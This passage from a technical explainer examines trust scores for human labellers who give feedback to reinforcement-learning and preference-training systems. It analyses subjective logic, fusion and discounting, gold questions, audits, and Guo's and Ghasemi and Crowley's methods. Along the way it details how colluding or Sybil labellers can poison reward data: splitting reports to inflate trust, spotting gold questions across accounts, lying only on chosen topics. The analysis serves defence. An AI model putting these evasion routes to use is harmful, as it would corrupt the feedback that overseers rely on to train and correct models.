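Dezert and colleagues call this fusion rule illogical. They argue that when two sources both believe something, the product of their beliefs should add directly to the combined belief. Dempster's rule, the usual way of combining evidence in the older theory, does this, although they have doubts about that rule too. Suppose someone splits a labeller's 20 answers into two halves, each with eight right and two wrong. The fusion rule, which adds the counts, gives a belief of 0.727 and a trust score of 0.773, close to the actual success rate of 80%. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.857 because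 it treats the agreement between the halves as further support. Adding counts is clearly better when the opinions come from counts. The objection is stronger when experts state their beliefs directly, without counting anything.

Fusion assumes the records are independent. If both projects had logged the same ten answers, merging the records would cut the uncertainty from 0.167 to 0.091 even though the company had learned nothing new.

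Opinions with no uncertainty cause a different problem because they correspond to an infinite amount of evidence. If the company gave its own staff a belief of 1, no finite record of wrong answers could lower trust in them, even if an attacker took over one of their accounts. Škorić and colleagues exclude such opinions. The formulas for b, d and u never produce one from a finite record, so the risk comes from values that someone enters by hand.

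### Discounting a second-hand report

An operator may also want to use another organisation's assessment of a labeller. Suppose a partner platform reports the adversary's record from the table, and the operator's opinion of the partner's reports is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. Trust discounting multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by the operator's belief in the partner, and assigns everything left over to uncertainty:

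- belief: 0.8 × 0.111 = 0.089
- disbelief: 0.8 × 0.778 = 0.622
- uncertainty: 1 − 0.089 − 0.622 = 0.289

At a base rate of 0.5, the labeller's trust is now 0.233 instead of 0.167. The operator still has good reason to be wary of this person, but less than if the operator had seen the answers directly.

The operator's doubts about the partner become uncertainty about the labeller. If the operator completely disbelieved the partner, the report would have no effect, and the operator would hold the same opinion of the labeller as of a newcomer. That is sensible if the partner is careless. For a partner who reliably lies, Jøsang and a co-author proposed another version of the calculation, which turns a distrusted source's disbelief into belief.

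Subjective logic also separates trust in a person's work from trust in their recommendations. An accurate labeller may judge other labellers poorly or vouch for accomplices. An operator who lets labellers recommend one another therefore needs a separate opinion about each labeller's recommendations, based on its own evidence.

### Double counting and evidence-based subjective logic

Discounting and fusion can give inconsistent results when used together. In an example from Škorić and colleagues, Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday, then reports both results to Alice. She can discount each report and fuse the results, or fuse the reports and discount once. The order should not matter, but it does:

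| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's opinion of Bob | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Bob's opinion on Monday | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Bob's opinion on Tuesday | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Discount each, then fuse | 0.314 | 0.341 | 0.345 |
| Fuse, then discount once | 0.227 | 0.324 | 0.449 |

Škorić and colleagues trace the discrepancy to double counting. Ordinary discounting mixes the evidence about Bob's reliability with Bob's evidence about chocolate. When Alice discounts Bob's two reports separately and then fuses them, she counts the evidence about Bob twice, which makes her too certain.

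A dishonest partner could exploit this. Suppose the operator's belief in a partner is 0.8, and the partner claims that a labeller gave 100 right answers and no wrong ones. If the partner sends the claim as one report, it counts as about seven right answers after discounting, and the labeller's trust becomes 0.89. If the partner sends ten reports of ten right answers each, and the operator discounts each one before fusing them, they count as 40 right answers and trust rises to 0.98.

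The standard precaution is to arrange the calculation so that each opinion appears only once. Here the operator would fuse the partner's reports first. But when people vouch for one another along crossing or circular paths, this may be impossible unless the operator discards some of the recommendations.

Škorić and colleagues propose evidence-based subjective logic as an alternative. It leaves fusion unchanged but applies discounting to the evidence. Discounting multiplies the source's reported counts of right and wrong answers by a weight between 0 and 1, such as the belief in that source. At a weight of 0.8, the adversary's two right and 14 wrong answers become 1.6 and 11.2. The resulting opinion has belief 0.108, disbelief 0.757 and uncertainty 0.135, with a trust score of 0.176. The partner's 100 right answers now count as 80 whether they arrive in one report or ten.

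They compared the methods on a simulated network in which evidence passed to one user through a chain of recommendations. When they increased the negative evidence at the far end of the chain from 90 to 900, the amount that reached the user rose from 37 to 375 under the new rule, but only from 0.28 to 0.32 under ordinary discounting in its one-appearance form.

They also used records from Tribler, a file-sharing program, with 10,364 nodes grouped into 200 clusters. With belief as the weight, the new calculation converged after 47 rounds, while a version with ordinary discounting had not converged after 1,000.

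Under ordinary discounting, the belief that results from a report can never exceed the operator's belief in its source. The new rule has no such limit, so a source with a weight of 0.05 could claim 10,000 right answers and have 500 of them count, which is enough for a trust score of 0.998. Škorić and colleagues similarly warn that a nearly certain opinion can overwhelm direct evidence even when it comes through a source that deserves little trust. An operator using this rule should limit how much evidence any one source can report. The researchers left slander, self-promotion and Sybil attacks, in which one person runs many accounts, to future work. Their experiments support the consistency of the arithmetic but do not test its resistance to manipulation.

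The objection that subjective logic only renames Beta statistics is therefore right about the basic score. It also applies to fusion, which adds counts, something Beta statistics does just as well. Discounting adds a rule for second-hand reports, which a plain Beta score lacks, although a statistician could build a separate model of each source's honesty. Discounting is also the least well-founded part of subjective logic.

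Little of this matters to an operator who scores labellers only on their own answers. Guo and colleagues never pass trust from one trainer to another, so the discounting problem does not arise in their system. They use the uncertainty figure when combining feedback, but they could calculate it from the same two totals without the theory.

### More than two possible answers

Some tasks offer more than two choices, such as sorting a reply into one of four categories. The operator can still record each answer as right or wrong and use the same formulas, but a base rate of 0.5 is no longer neutral. Someone who clicks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a base rate of 0.5 gives a newcomer more trust than a random clicker deserves. Jøsang's default of 1/k for each of k possibilities would give a base rate of 0.25.

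A multinomial opinion goes further by giving each possible outcome its own belief. If R is the total evidence and r is the evidence for one outcome, then

belief in the outcome = r / (R + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (R + 2)

probability of the outcome = belief + base rate × uncertainty

The opinion has a single uncertainty value, and the base rates of its outcomes add up to 1. The opinion corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.

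An operator could use this to record the direction of a labeller's mistakes. Consider two people who have each judged 12 checked preference pairs and got eight right. One made two mistakes that favoured the longer answer and two that favoured the shorter. The other made four mistakes, all favouring the longer answer, as someone trying to lengthen a model's replies would. A right-or-wrong opinion gives both people the same trust score of 0.643. With three outcomes and equal base rates, the opinions differ:

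| Outcome | Mixed mistakes | Mistakes all favouring length |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| Wrong, favouring the longer answer | 0.190 | 0.333 |
| Wrong, favouring the shorter answer | 0.190 | 0.048 |

The pattern is only a hint, because if honest mistakes are equally likely to go either way, four of them will all go in the same direction one time in eight. The operator also has to choose the categories in advance, so this record would not help against an attacker who cared about something other than length.

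With three outcomes, a prior weight of 2 gives each outcome two-thirds of an imaginary answer, so the prior no longer makes all combinations of probabilities equally likely. A weight of 3 would make them equally likely. The choice noticeably affects an opinion based on 12 answers but has almost no effect on one based on several hundred.

Sometimes the checker can tell that an answer was wrong but not in which direction. Jøsang's hyper opinions let the operator assign belief to a group of outcomes, such as "wrong in either direction", and so keep the evidence without guessing the direction.

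## Finding evidence about labellers when the right answer is unknown

A trust score cannot be more accurate than the rule used to judge a labeller's answers right or wrong. Operators can use four sources of evidence.

| Source of evidence | Extra cost | What it can mark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions, whose answers the operator already knows | Preparing them, and paying for answers that teach the system nothing | Answers to the gold questions only | Labellers may recognise them |
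| Agreement with the combined answer | Several labels per question | Every answer to those questions | The crowd can be wrong together |
| Agreement with individual peers | Several labels per question, with planned overlap | Questions that two labellers share | Colluders support one another |
| Expert audits | An expert's time for each check | A small sample of answers | Most lies fall outside the sample |

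### Gold questions

The operator mixes gold questions, whose answers are already known, in with ordinary ones and compares each labeller's answers with the known ones. This check doesn't depend on other labellers, so it still works when most of them are bad. Gold questions catch carelessness well, since someone who clicks at random has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten two-option questions all right.

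Gold questions, whose correct answers are already known, are much less likely to catch a labeller who reverses 3 answers in 100 than one who reverses many. If 5 of those 100 questions are gold and the labeller cannot tell which, there is about a 14% chance that at least one of the three reversed answers is to a gold question. The real chance is probably lower, because a question can serve as gold only if its answer is clear, while attacks such as RankPoison reverse labels on pairs that honest people find hard to choose between.

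An attacker with several accounts may also learn to recognise gold questions, because operators reuse them. Suppose 30 accounts answer 100 questions each, 5 of them drawn from a pool of 50 gold questions, and every ordinary question goes to only one labeller. Any question that reaches two of the accounts must be gold. By comparing the questions its accounts received, the attacker could identify about 41 of the 50 and answer them all correctly. The operator can make this harder by retiring gold questions after a few uses, or by sending ordinary questions to several people so that a repeated question is not necessarily gold.

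On matters of taste, a gold answer is just the operator's own preference, and a sincere dissenter will keep failing.

Many operators have few or no gold questions. In that case, researchers studying unreliable crowd workers infer reliability from the pattern of labels, according to *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024). This Guo is not the Southampton researcher.

### Agreement with the combined answer

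Guo and colleagues' system combines the trainers' answers and treats the result as correct, so it needs no gold questions. It then increases alpha for each trainer who gave that answer and beta for each who did not, by larger amounts when the result was more decisive. This costs nothing beyond the labels the operator has already bought, and it checks every label.

The method needs a stronger assumption than Guo and colleagues' honest majority, which requires only that most labellers beat chance. Suppose six of ten labellers are right 60% of the time and the other four always lie. The assumption holds, but the right answer wins a majority only when all six are correct, which happens less than 5% of the time. Because the system starts with equal trust in everyone, about three-quarters of its early decisions would be wrong, and each wrong decision would raise its trust in the liars.

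The assumption is also about the whole pool of labellers, but only a few of them judge each question. If 30% of a large pool always lie and the operator picks five people at random for each question, liars will be in the majority on about 16% of questions.

In one simulation, Guo included only groups whose average accuracy was above 0.5, because advisors below that level can distort the trust estimates when there is no ground truth. Guo also warns that a wrong decision can lower trust in the people who were right, which makes the next wrong decision more likely.

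Agreement can also reward people who contribute nothing. In another of Guo's examples, 95% of answers are positive, so an advisor who always answers "positive" earns a trust score of about 95%. An attacker could earn trust this way with no effort and lie on the rare negative cases.

A smaller distortion arises because each labeller's own vote helps to decide the answer used to mark that labeller. If four people are each right 80% of the time and a fifth clicks at random, the fifth will agree with the majority 58% of the time rather than 50%, because their vote breaks ties among the other four. Marking each labeller against the combined answer of the others removes this advantage.

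### Judging advice by one's own estimate

In endogenous discounting, an operator who already has an estimate of the right answer trusts advice that matches it and discounts advice that does not. This method is flawed because it counts the estimate twice.

Suppose earlier labels put the probability that A is better than B at 0.7. Two new labellers, each right 80% of the time, then disagree. Their answers cancel out, so the probability should stay at 0.7. But if the operator first raises the trust of the labeller who chose A to 0.85 and lowers the other's to 0.65, Bayes' rule gives 0.88. The operator becomes much more confident without learning anything about the question. If the first estimate was wrong, this procedure makes it harder to correct. An attacker who answered early enough to shape the estimate could use the procedure to discredit honest labellers who answered later.

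Disagreement on other questions can still be good evidence about a labeller. It is a mistake, though, to mark an answer against an estimate and then use that mark to weight the same answer. Guo and colleagues' system avoids this when a question first comes up, because it combines the answers using trust from earlier questions and updates the scores afterwards. But it also reviews stored answers using the latest trust scores, which include the marks it gave those answers. An operator could avoid this double counting by leaving a question's own evidence out of the scores when reviewing it.

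### Agreement with peers

Labellers can also be compared with one another before anyone settles the right answer. If two labellers are right with probabilities p1 and p2 on two-option questions, and they err independently, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2·p1 − 1) × (2·p2 − 1)

The rates at which three labellers agree with one another narrow their accuracies to two possibilities. Suppose the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. These rates fit labellers who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. They also fit labellers who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, because reversing everyone's answers leaves the agreement rates unchanged. An operator can choose between these explanations only by assuming that most labellers are honest or by checking some answers independently.

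The best-known method for learning from agreement between labellers is the Dawid-Skene model, which dates from the late 1970s. It describes each labeller with a table of error rates, which records how often they give each answer when a particular answer is true. The operator starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates everyone's error rates against it, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stop changing much.

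Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the model assumes that labellers' answers are independent given the true answer and that each labeller's error rate is the same for every item. Colluders violate the first assumption, and users who lie only on certain items violate the second. Under the formula above, two accounts that always submit identical answers must either both be always right or both be always wrong, so an operator may mistake copying for expertise.

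Guo leaves correlated advisors to future work, whether their answers are correlated because they have similar knowledge or because they cheat. Even without an attacker, the method's advantage over its rivals shrank in some tests when Guo replaced simulated advisors with programs that classify handwritten digits. Guo attributes this to correlation between the programs and to some images being harder than others.

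Coverage is another problem. Two labellers who each judge 100 pairs chosen at random from 30,000 will share a third of a pair on average, so the operator has to plan the overlap and pay for the repeated labels.

### When hostile labellers are in the majority

Some methods limit the harm from colluders without scoring anyone. Guo and Kong study a single question answered by experts, up to k of whom are adversaries who know the right answer, see everyone else's reports and coordinate. Under one common measure of error, the best rule is to discard the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. With ten votes and k = 2, a 6–4 split becomes 4–2, and an 8–2 split becomes unanimous.

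This protection weakens as the adversaries' share, γ, approaches one half. Guo and Kong's bound on the extra error is proportional to γ/(1 − 2γ), which is 0.125 when γ is 10%, 0.75 when it is 30% and 2 when it is 40%. The rule is optimal only when γ is below a threshold that depends on how informative the honest reports are.

*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) examines what happens when biased evaluators outnumber honest ones. In its model, each evaluator reports the true reward plus a systematic bias and random noise, and the learner sees only these reports. If the average report favours the wrong action, a learner that gets better at earning approval will settle on that action.

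They measure the damage as regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the truly best action. If the action that evaluators favour is worse than the best one by Δ, regret after T steps is at least

T·Δ − O(√(T ln T))

The second term grows more slowly than the first, so regret eventually grows linearly. With a gap of 0.5, the system loses about 500 units of reward every further 1,000 steps. Collecting more feedback from the same people does not help.

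Ghasemi and Crowley present this as a proof that consensus methods, including Dawid-Skene, fail. The proof covers learners that do well according to the average report, while their evidence against Dawid-Skene comes from a simulation with ten actions and ten evaluators. The method did well when 20% of the evaluators were biased but failed when most were. At 80%, its regret grew as fast as that of simple averaging.

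Their alternative marks evaluators against "axioms", facts or rules that the system can check without asking the crowd. All evaluators start with equal weight. On about 10% of steps, the system compares each report with the axiom and multiplies that evaluator's weight by

exp(−η × size of the discrepancy)

where η sets how harsh the penalty is. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses the weighted average of the reports as the reward. The biased group loses its influence exponentially fast, provided every honest evaluator is closer to the axioms on average than every biased one.

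The claim of recovery with 80% biased evaluators rests on three simulated settings, one of which is a ten-by-ten grid with a goal worth 20 points and lava squares worth −50. The biased evaluators report −1 for lava. They also award 10 points for a "candy" square that is really worth −0.1, which rewards the learner for going there instead of to the goal. The axiom gives the true value of lava. With η at 0.5, a single check on a lava square reduces a biased evaluator's weight by a factor of about 44 billion relative to the weight of an evaluator who reports −50.

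The check works so well because it tests what evaluators report about lava, and their lies about lava are enormous. If they reported lava honestly and lied only about the candy, they would pass the check and still mislead the learner.

The second setting is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It should move forward, but 80% of its evaluators reward it for standing still. The robot learned to hop roughly as well as one trained on the true reward. Ghasemi and Crowley describe the axiom here as a simple test of progress, but in their list of settings they give it as the true reward. If the list is correct, the system had the right answer on one step in ten, and the result is little evidence of how well checks based on a few safety rules would work.

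In the third setting, the simulation with ten actions, the method also succeeded when 80% of the evaluators were biased. When all of them were biased, it did no better than the unprotected learner. Ghasemi and Crowley report that every evaluator's weight falls to zero in that case, but this cannot happen in the algorithm as printed, because the weights always add up to 1. Subjective-logic trust scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an operator with reliable evidence can distrust the entire crowd.

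Ghasemi and Crowley also argue that an attacker who adapts must become almost honest to keep any influence. If the axiom is right on average but typically off by σ, an evaluator whose bias exceeds 2σ will lose weight. This should reassure an operator only if σ is small. If σ is 1, an evaluator can have a bias of up to 2 without losing weight, which is enough to reverse a choice between actions that differ by 0.5.

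A hostile majority especially distorts scores based on agreement. Suppose three colluders and two honest people judge the same 20 questions, the colluders always lie, and each comparison with the majority counts as one full piece of evidence. At a base rate of 0.5, each colluder ends with a trust score of 0.95 and each honest labeller with 0.05. Uncertainty falls to 0.09 for all five, even though every piece of evidence was wrong.

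### Why feedback alone may not be enough

Many attackers would lie only on certain topics. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) study evaluators who are honest in some contexts and biased in others. They claim that when honest evaluators are a minority on a topic, some cases can't be solved by any method from feedback alone. To support this, they compare two situations that produce the same feedback but have different right answers.

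The printed proof has a gap because a learner could tell its two situations apart. Every evaluator gives the same scores on average in one, while a minority dissents in the other. A small change repairs the argument. Suppose three of ten labellers always choose the better answer, three always choose the worse one, and four answer at random. One group of three says A and the other says B, and the honest group is whichever chose the better answer. The labels look the same whether A or B is better, so no calculation can identify the honest group. The attackers do not need a majority of the crowd, since here they only match the honest labellers in number.

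A learner without outside information can only guess, and in the worse of the two situations its regret is at least

¼ × Δ × μ × T

where Δ is the gap between the two answers and μ is the share of questions on the disputed topic. Trust earned on other topics does not help, because the liars are honest there.

If the operator can safely assume that honest labellers outnumber liars on the disputed topic, the larger group must be the honest one. Otherwise the operator needs information from outside the crowd. Ghasemi and Crowley model this information as audits, which reveal on randomly chosen rounds whether the action was good. If the operator audits 5% of questions and the disputed topic makes up 10%, only one question in 200 yields a useful audit on average. Halving the gap between the answers roughly quadruples the number of useful audits needed.

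Their method learns a separate trust function for each evaluator, which predicts from the features of a question whether that person will be reliable on it. Only audits update these functions. The crowd's ordinary feedback still trains the reward estimate, weighted by the predicted trust. Ignoring factors that grow slowly, they bound the regret by

√(T·V/p) + d·√T + ε·T

Here p is the audit rate, V measures how complicated the pattern of lying is, d is the number of features that describe a question, and ε is the amount of bias the system tolerates in a trusted evaluator. Cutting the audit rate to a quarter doubles the first term. The last term grows linearly, so even a small tolerated bias eventually makes it large.

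The bound depends on several assumptions. The boundary between an evaluator's honest and dishonest topics must be simple enough for the system to learn, and it must not move. Audits must identify reliable evaluators better than chance. Any bias that the system wrongly trusts must affect its estimates. Ghasemi and Crowley exclude attackers who corrupt the audits.

A simulation tested the method on questions with 20 features, five possible actions and ten evaluators. Two evaluators were honest, three were honest on half of the possible questions and reversed their scores on the rest, and five gave nearly full marks to everything. The method's regret levelled off near 100, while regret grew linearly for learners that used the mean or median score. An audit rate below about 1% was too low for the system to learn whom to trust, and raising it above about 5% helped little.

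Ghasemi and Crowley call this an 80% adversarial crowd, which overstates the threat, because the five flatterers gave every action the same score and so did not favour a wrong one. The mean score favoured a wrong action only on the questions where the three part-time liars outvoted the two honest evaluators, which was about half of them. The median did even worse than the mean, probably because half of the scores were always near the maximum. A more useful comparison would be with a learner that uses the audits and ignores the crowd. Ghasemi and Crowley list one among their baselines but do not say how it performed when they discuss the results.

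The results still support keeping a separate trust score for each topic, although each score then rests on less evidence. Suppose a labeller answers 1,000 questions and experts audit 50 of them. A single opinion based on all 50 audits has an uncertainty of 0.04. If the audited questions are divided evenly among ten topics, each topic's opinion is based on five audits and has an uncertainty of 0.29.

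Ghasemi and Crowley also show why it makes sense to be cautious about trusting evaluators when there is this little evidence. Trusting a biased evaluator produces an error that more data will not remove, while wrongly distrusting an honest one only wastes data. Discarding three-quarters of the useful feedback roughly doubles the part of the regret that comes from learning the rewards.

### Making the most of expert audits

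Experts can audit labellers by choosing which answers to check after they have been submitted. The main advantage of audits over gold questions is that an attacker can't recognise which answers will be checked. But a small sample can still miss most of the lies. If 30 accounts each tell three lies in 100 answers and experts check a random 5%, only about four accounts will have even one lie checked. An honest labeller who is right 95% of the time would fail more audits on average than these attackers, who are right 97% of the time.

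Audits are more effective when the operator directs them at the questions where a wrong reward would do the most harm. Auditing a random 5% of 30,000 labels, or 1,500 labels, would find only four or five of the 90 lies. If all 90 lies concerned a topic with 1,000 labels, the same budget could cover the whole topic. But the operator would have to guess the attacker's target, and would learn little about labellers who never worked on that topic.

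The number of audits need not grow with the crowd. Guo and Kong describe work by Steinhardt and others on a rating task in which only some workers were reliable. By judging a small number of items, a manager could identify almost all the high-quality items, and the number to judge did not increase with the number of workers.

Experts disagree too, particularly about preferences. An operator could have two experts judge each audited pair separately and count the result only when they agree, but this doubles the experts' work and excludes the most contested pairs.

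The operator should also keep evidence from audits separate from evidence of agreement. Suppose a labeller has matched the crowd on 90 of 100 questions but passed only two of eight audits. Adding the totals gives a trust score of 0.85 at a base rate of 0.5, because the agreements far outnumber the audits. The audits alone give 0.3. The labeller may be a colluder whose accomplices supplied the agreement, or the experts may have chosen eight unusually hard questions. An operator who saw only the pooled score would have no reason to find out which.

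## Combining the feedback and updating trust, step by step

When an operator judges labellers by their agreement with the combined answer, the same calculation has to produce both that answer and the evidence about each labeller. Guo and colleagues' system runs this calculation once for every question.

An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Advise, a Bayesian method for learning from human feedback, to a group of trainers and estimated each trainer's reliability. Guo and colleagues therefore overstate the novelty of their system when they call it the first interactive reinforcement learning system that can combine advice from several trainers. Their own contribution is a rule that combines the answers by mixing two older methods.

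### The calculation for one question

Suppose several labellers have judged the same action, some answering "good" and some "bad". The system already has a trust score t and an uncertainty for each labeller. A newcomer has a trust score of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1. The system uses two methods to calculate the probability that "good" is right.

The Bayesian method compares how likely this set of answers would be if the action were good with how likely it would be if the action were bad. It treats t as the probability that a labeller is right and assumes that labellers err independently:

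L(good) = product of t for those who said "good" × product of (1 − t) for those who said "bad"

L(bad) = product of (1 − t) for those who said "good" × product of t for those who said "bad"

If π is the probability that an action is good before anyone answers, Bayes' rule gives

Bayesian P(good) = π·L(good) / (π·L(good) + (1 − π)·L(bad))

In his thesis, Guo sets π to 0.5 when the operator has no prior information.

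Weighted voting is simpler. Each labeller's vote counts for t, and the share of the votes serves as the probability:

voting P(good) = sum of t for those who said "good" / sum of t for everyone who answered

The system then averages the two results, using the average uncertainty U of the people who answered as the weight:

P(good) = (1 − U) × Bayesian P(good) + U × voting P(good)

P(bad) is 1 − P(good). The system chooses the more likely answer and gives the agent the matching reward. In Guo's tests of different kinds of feedback, the reward was 0 for a good action and −1 for a bad one, because an agent that earns points for good actions may go round in a loop to collect more.

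The last step produces the evidence:

confidence value = |P(good) − P(bad)|

The system adds the confidence value to alpha for everyone who gave the winning answer and to beta for everyone else. A decision at 0.95 against 0.05 therefore counts as nine-tenths of a checked answer, and one at 0.55 against 0.45 counts as a tenth. Guo calls this a cautious strategy, since a doubtful decision may be wrong and should not change anyone's trust much. In a tie, the system picks an answer at random and nobody's trust changes.

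The caution applies only to trust. The agent gets the same full reward whether the decision was nearly certain or nearly a tie.

Anyone programming the method should use the thesis's formulas, given here. The 2022 paper prints the same weighted-voting formula for both answers, one that adds up the trust of the people who said "good". If five newcomers split three to two in favour of "good", both answers would get 0.6 and the confidence value would be zero. No evidence would ever accumulate, so every later question would also end in a tie. The paper gives a negative reward unless "good" comes out ahead, so the agent would get one for everything it did.

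*Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision Making* (Guo, 2023), a short summary of the doctoral work, gives trust as alpha / (alpha + beta) and uncertainty as 2 / (alpha + beta). At a base rate of 0.5, these formulas match the thesis if alpha and beta both start at 1. If they started at 0, a newcomer's trust would be zero divided by zero.

### What a distrusted labeller's answer is worth

In the Bayesian calculation, each answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by t / (1 − t), where t is the user's trust score. A score of 0.8 multiplies the odds by four, a score of 0.5 leaves them unchanged, and a score of 0.2 divides them by four. The system therefore treats an answer from anyone with a trust score below 0.5 as evidence for the other answer.

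Weighted voting never does this. Someone with a trust score of 0.2 still adds 0.2 to the side they chose.

The earlier table of records includes a careful labeller with a trust score of 0.75 and an adversary with a score of 0.167. If only the careful labeller answers, and says "bad", the Bayesian probability of "bad" is 0.75. If the adversary then answers "good", that probability rises to 0.94, whereas in the weighted vote the share for "bad" falls from 1 to 0.82.

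The Bayesian part therefore gets useful information from a constant liar without anyone flagging the account. But if an honest person's trust falls below 0.5 by mistake, their true answers count as evidence for false ones. Weighted voting wastes the liar's information, but at worst it gives the honest person's answers no weight.

### Why the system mixes two methods

If the trust scores are accurate and labellers err independently, Bayes' rule is the best way to combine their answers. But it is sensitive to mistakes in the scores because it multiplies the odds they imply. One labeller at 0.95 has odds of 0.95/0.05 = 19, which outweighs two labellers at 0.8, whose odds of 4 each multiply to 16. If the first labeller is really right only 60% of the time and scored 0.95 through early luck, the system will overrule the two better labellers. In a weighted vote, those two would win by 1.6 to 0.95.

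Guo tested this trade-off with 50 simulated advisors whose true accuracies averaged 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3. The system used only a trust score for each advisor, which started as a random number between 0 and 1 and moved towards the advisor's true accuracy in 100 steps. For an advisor with a true accuracy of 0.8, a score that started at 0.3 would reach 0.55 halfway and almost 0.8 at the last step. At each step, Guo used both methods to decide 10,000 two-option questions, each answered by an average of five advisors.

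Weighted voting generally did better while the trust scores were mostly random, and the Bayesian method overtook it as they became more accurate. The Bayesian method reverses answers from people with scores below 0.5. A random score is as likely to be below 0.5 as above it, so the method reverses answers as often as it accepts them, and at the first step it can do no better than chance. Weighted voting gives everyone a positive weight, so it still benefits from a crowd that is right more often than not.

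This is a good reason to start with voting and move to Bayes later, but a weaker reason to use average uncertainty to control the change. In the experiment, Guo varied the accuracy of the scores, whereas uncertainty depends only on the amount of evidence behind them. Accuracy rises as uncertainty falls if most of the evidence is correct. If the evidence is wrong, uncertainty falls just as fast, and the system moves to the Bayesian method when its scores are least fit for it.

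Early confidence values have a related weakness. While uncertainty is high, Guo and colleagues' confidence value comes almost entirely from a weighted vote. Yet they object that weighted voting without known answers cannot accurately represent how credible its result is.

Mixing also gives newcomers influence that they would not have under Bayes' rule alone. At a trust score of 0.5, a newcomer's answer has no effect on the Bayesian probability when π is 0.5. But it counts as half a vote in the other part of the calculation, and it raises the average uncertainty, which gives that part more weight. Suppose two labellers, each with 18 right answers and no wrong ones, say "bad". The Bayesian method alone puts the probability of "bad" above 0.99, however many newcomers disagree, but in the mixed calculation seven newcomers who say "good" are enough to overrule the two.

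### Five newcomers split three to two

Suppose five new labellers judge an agent's step in the grid, and three say "good" while two say "bad". All five have a trust score of 0.5, so the Bayesian probability is 0.5 for each answer. The weighted vote gives "good" 1.5 out of 2.5, or 0.6. Uncertainty is 1 for everyone, so only the weighted vote counts, and the result is 0.6 for "good" and 0.4 for "bad".

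The confidence value is 0.2. Alpha rises from 0 to 0.2 for the three users who said "good", and beta rises by the same amount for the other two. The three users now have a trust score of 1.2/2.2, or 0.545, and the other two have 1/2.2, or 0.455. Uncertainty falls to 0.909 for all five.

On a second question, the same three people again say "good" and the same two say "bad". The Bayesian probability of "good" is 0.713 and the weighted vote gives 0.643. The mixture is 0.649, close to the weighted vote because uncertainty is still high. The confidence value is about 0.30, and trust moves to about 0.60 for the three who said "good" and 0.40 for the other two. The table shows what happens if the split continues.

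| Question | Average uncertainty | Bayesian P(good) | Voting P(good) | Mixed P(good) | Confidence value | Trust of the three, afterwards | Trust of the two, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.20 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.713 | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.883 | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.46 | 0.662 | 0.338 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.992 | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.76 | 0.771 | 0.229 |
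| 10 | 0.25 | 0.9999 | 0.913 | 0.978 | 0.96 | 0.888 | 0.112 |

An operator would want this if the three are honest and the two are careless or hostile. The first decision changes little, and the system's confidence grows as the pattern repeats.

Now suppose the three are colluders who call a step towards the cliff "good", and the two are honest. Every number in the table stays the same, because the calculation uses only the answers, which don't show who is lying. The colluders' trust reaches 0.89 after ten questions and about 0.95 after 20, almost the same as if each decision had counted as a full piece of evidence. The small early steps delay their success by about three questions.

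The two honest labellers' disagreement also starts to help the colluders. On the second question, the colluders' three answers alone would give "good" a Bayesian probability of 0.633. Because the honest labellers' scores are already below 0.5, their "bad" answers raise that probability to 0.713. By the sixth question, the Bayesian part has more than half the weight in the mixture.

Guo acknowledges, when discussing a later experiment, that once malicious advisors have misled the trust model, they can sabotage future decisions.

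### Protecting the first few questions

The remedies Guo lists include adding some questions with known answers and several advisors of known high accuracy. He also tested one that needs no outside information, which is to ask everyone about the first few questions before going back to a selected group. He tried between one and 15 opening questions, and ten worked best.

A larger opening group helps when colluders are a minority of the whole pool. Suppose that 9 of 30 labellers always lie and the other 21 are right 80% of the time. If the operator picks five of them at random for the first question, the combined answer is right about 62% of the time, compared with about 83% if all 30 answer. A larger group doesn't help when colluders outnumber honest labellers in the whole pool, and it requires the operator to collect more answers to the first questions.

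Very small groups cause a different problem. If a newcomer is the only person to answer a question, their answer gets the entire weighted vote, so the confidence value is 1 and they earn a full piece of evidence for agreeing with themselves. Someone who always answered alone would reach a trust score of 0.90 after ten questions, whatever they said. In the 2022 experiment, where 50 trainers each had a 10% chance of answering, about 3% of questions would have had a single respondent. For thumbs-up votes on a chatbot, single respondents would be normal, because each user usually judges their own conversation. Comparing each labeller's answer only with the combined answer of the others would solve this, since a lone labeller would earn no evidence.

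### Asking again about a stored reward

During training, an agent may take the same step from the same square of the grid hundreds of times, and asking people every time would cost too much. The system therefore stores the answers for each combination of square and step and reuses them. Because this would also reuse any wrong reward, Guo and colleagues added a review model that sometimes triggers a new request for feedback.

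When the agent returns to a stored combination, the system repeats the calculation with the old answers and the latest trust scores. This gives a new confidence value, and the system asks again with probability

P(ask again) = 1 − new confidence value

If the system does not ask for new answers, the agent receives the recalculated reward, which can differ from the first because trust in the labellers has changed. If the system does ask, it pools the old and new answers and calculates again. It then replaces the evidence it last recorded for this combination with the new confidence value. Otherwise, a square that the agent visited 100 times would count as 100 separate checks of the same labellers.

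Suppose the three colluders have just succeeded on their first question and the agent takes the same step again. The updated trust scores raise the confidence value from its original 0.2 to 0.30, so the system has a 70% chance of asking again. Say it asks five honest newcomers, and four answer "bad" while one makes a mistake. With all ten answers pooled, "bad" wins by 0.56 to 0.44. The agent's reward is now correct, and the colluders' trust falls from 0.545 to 0.470.

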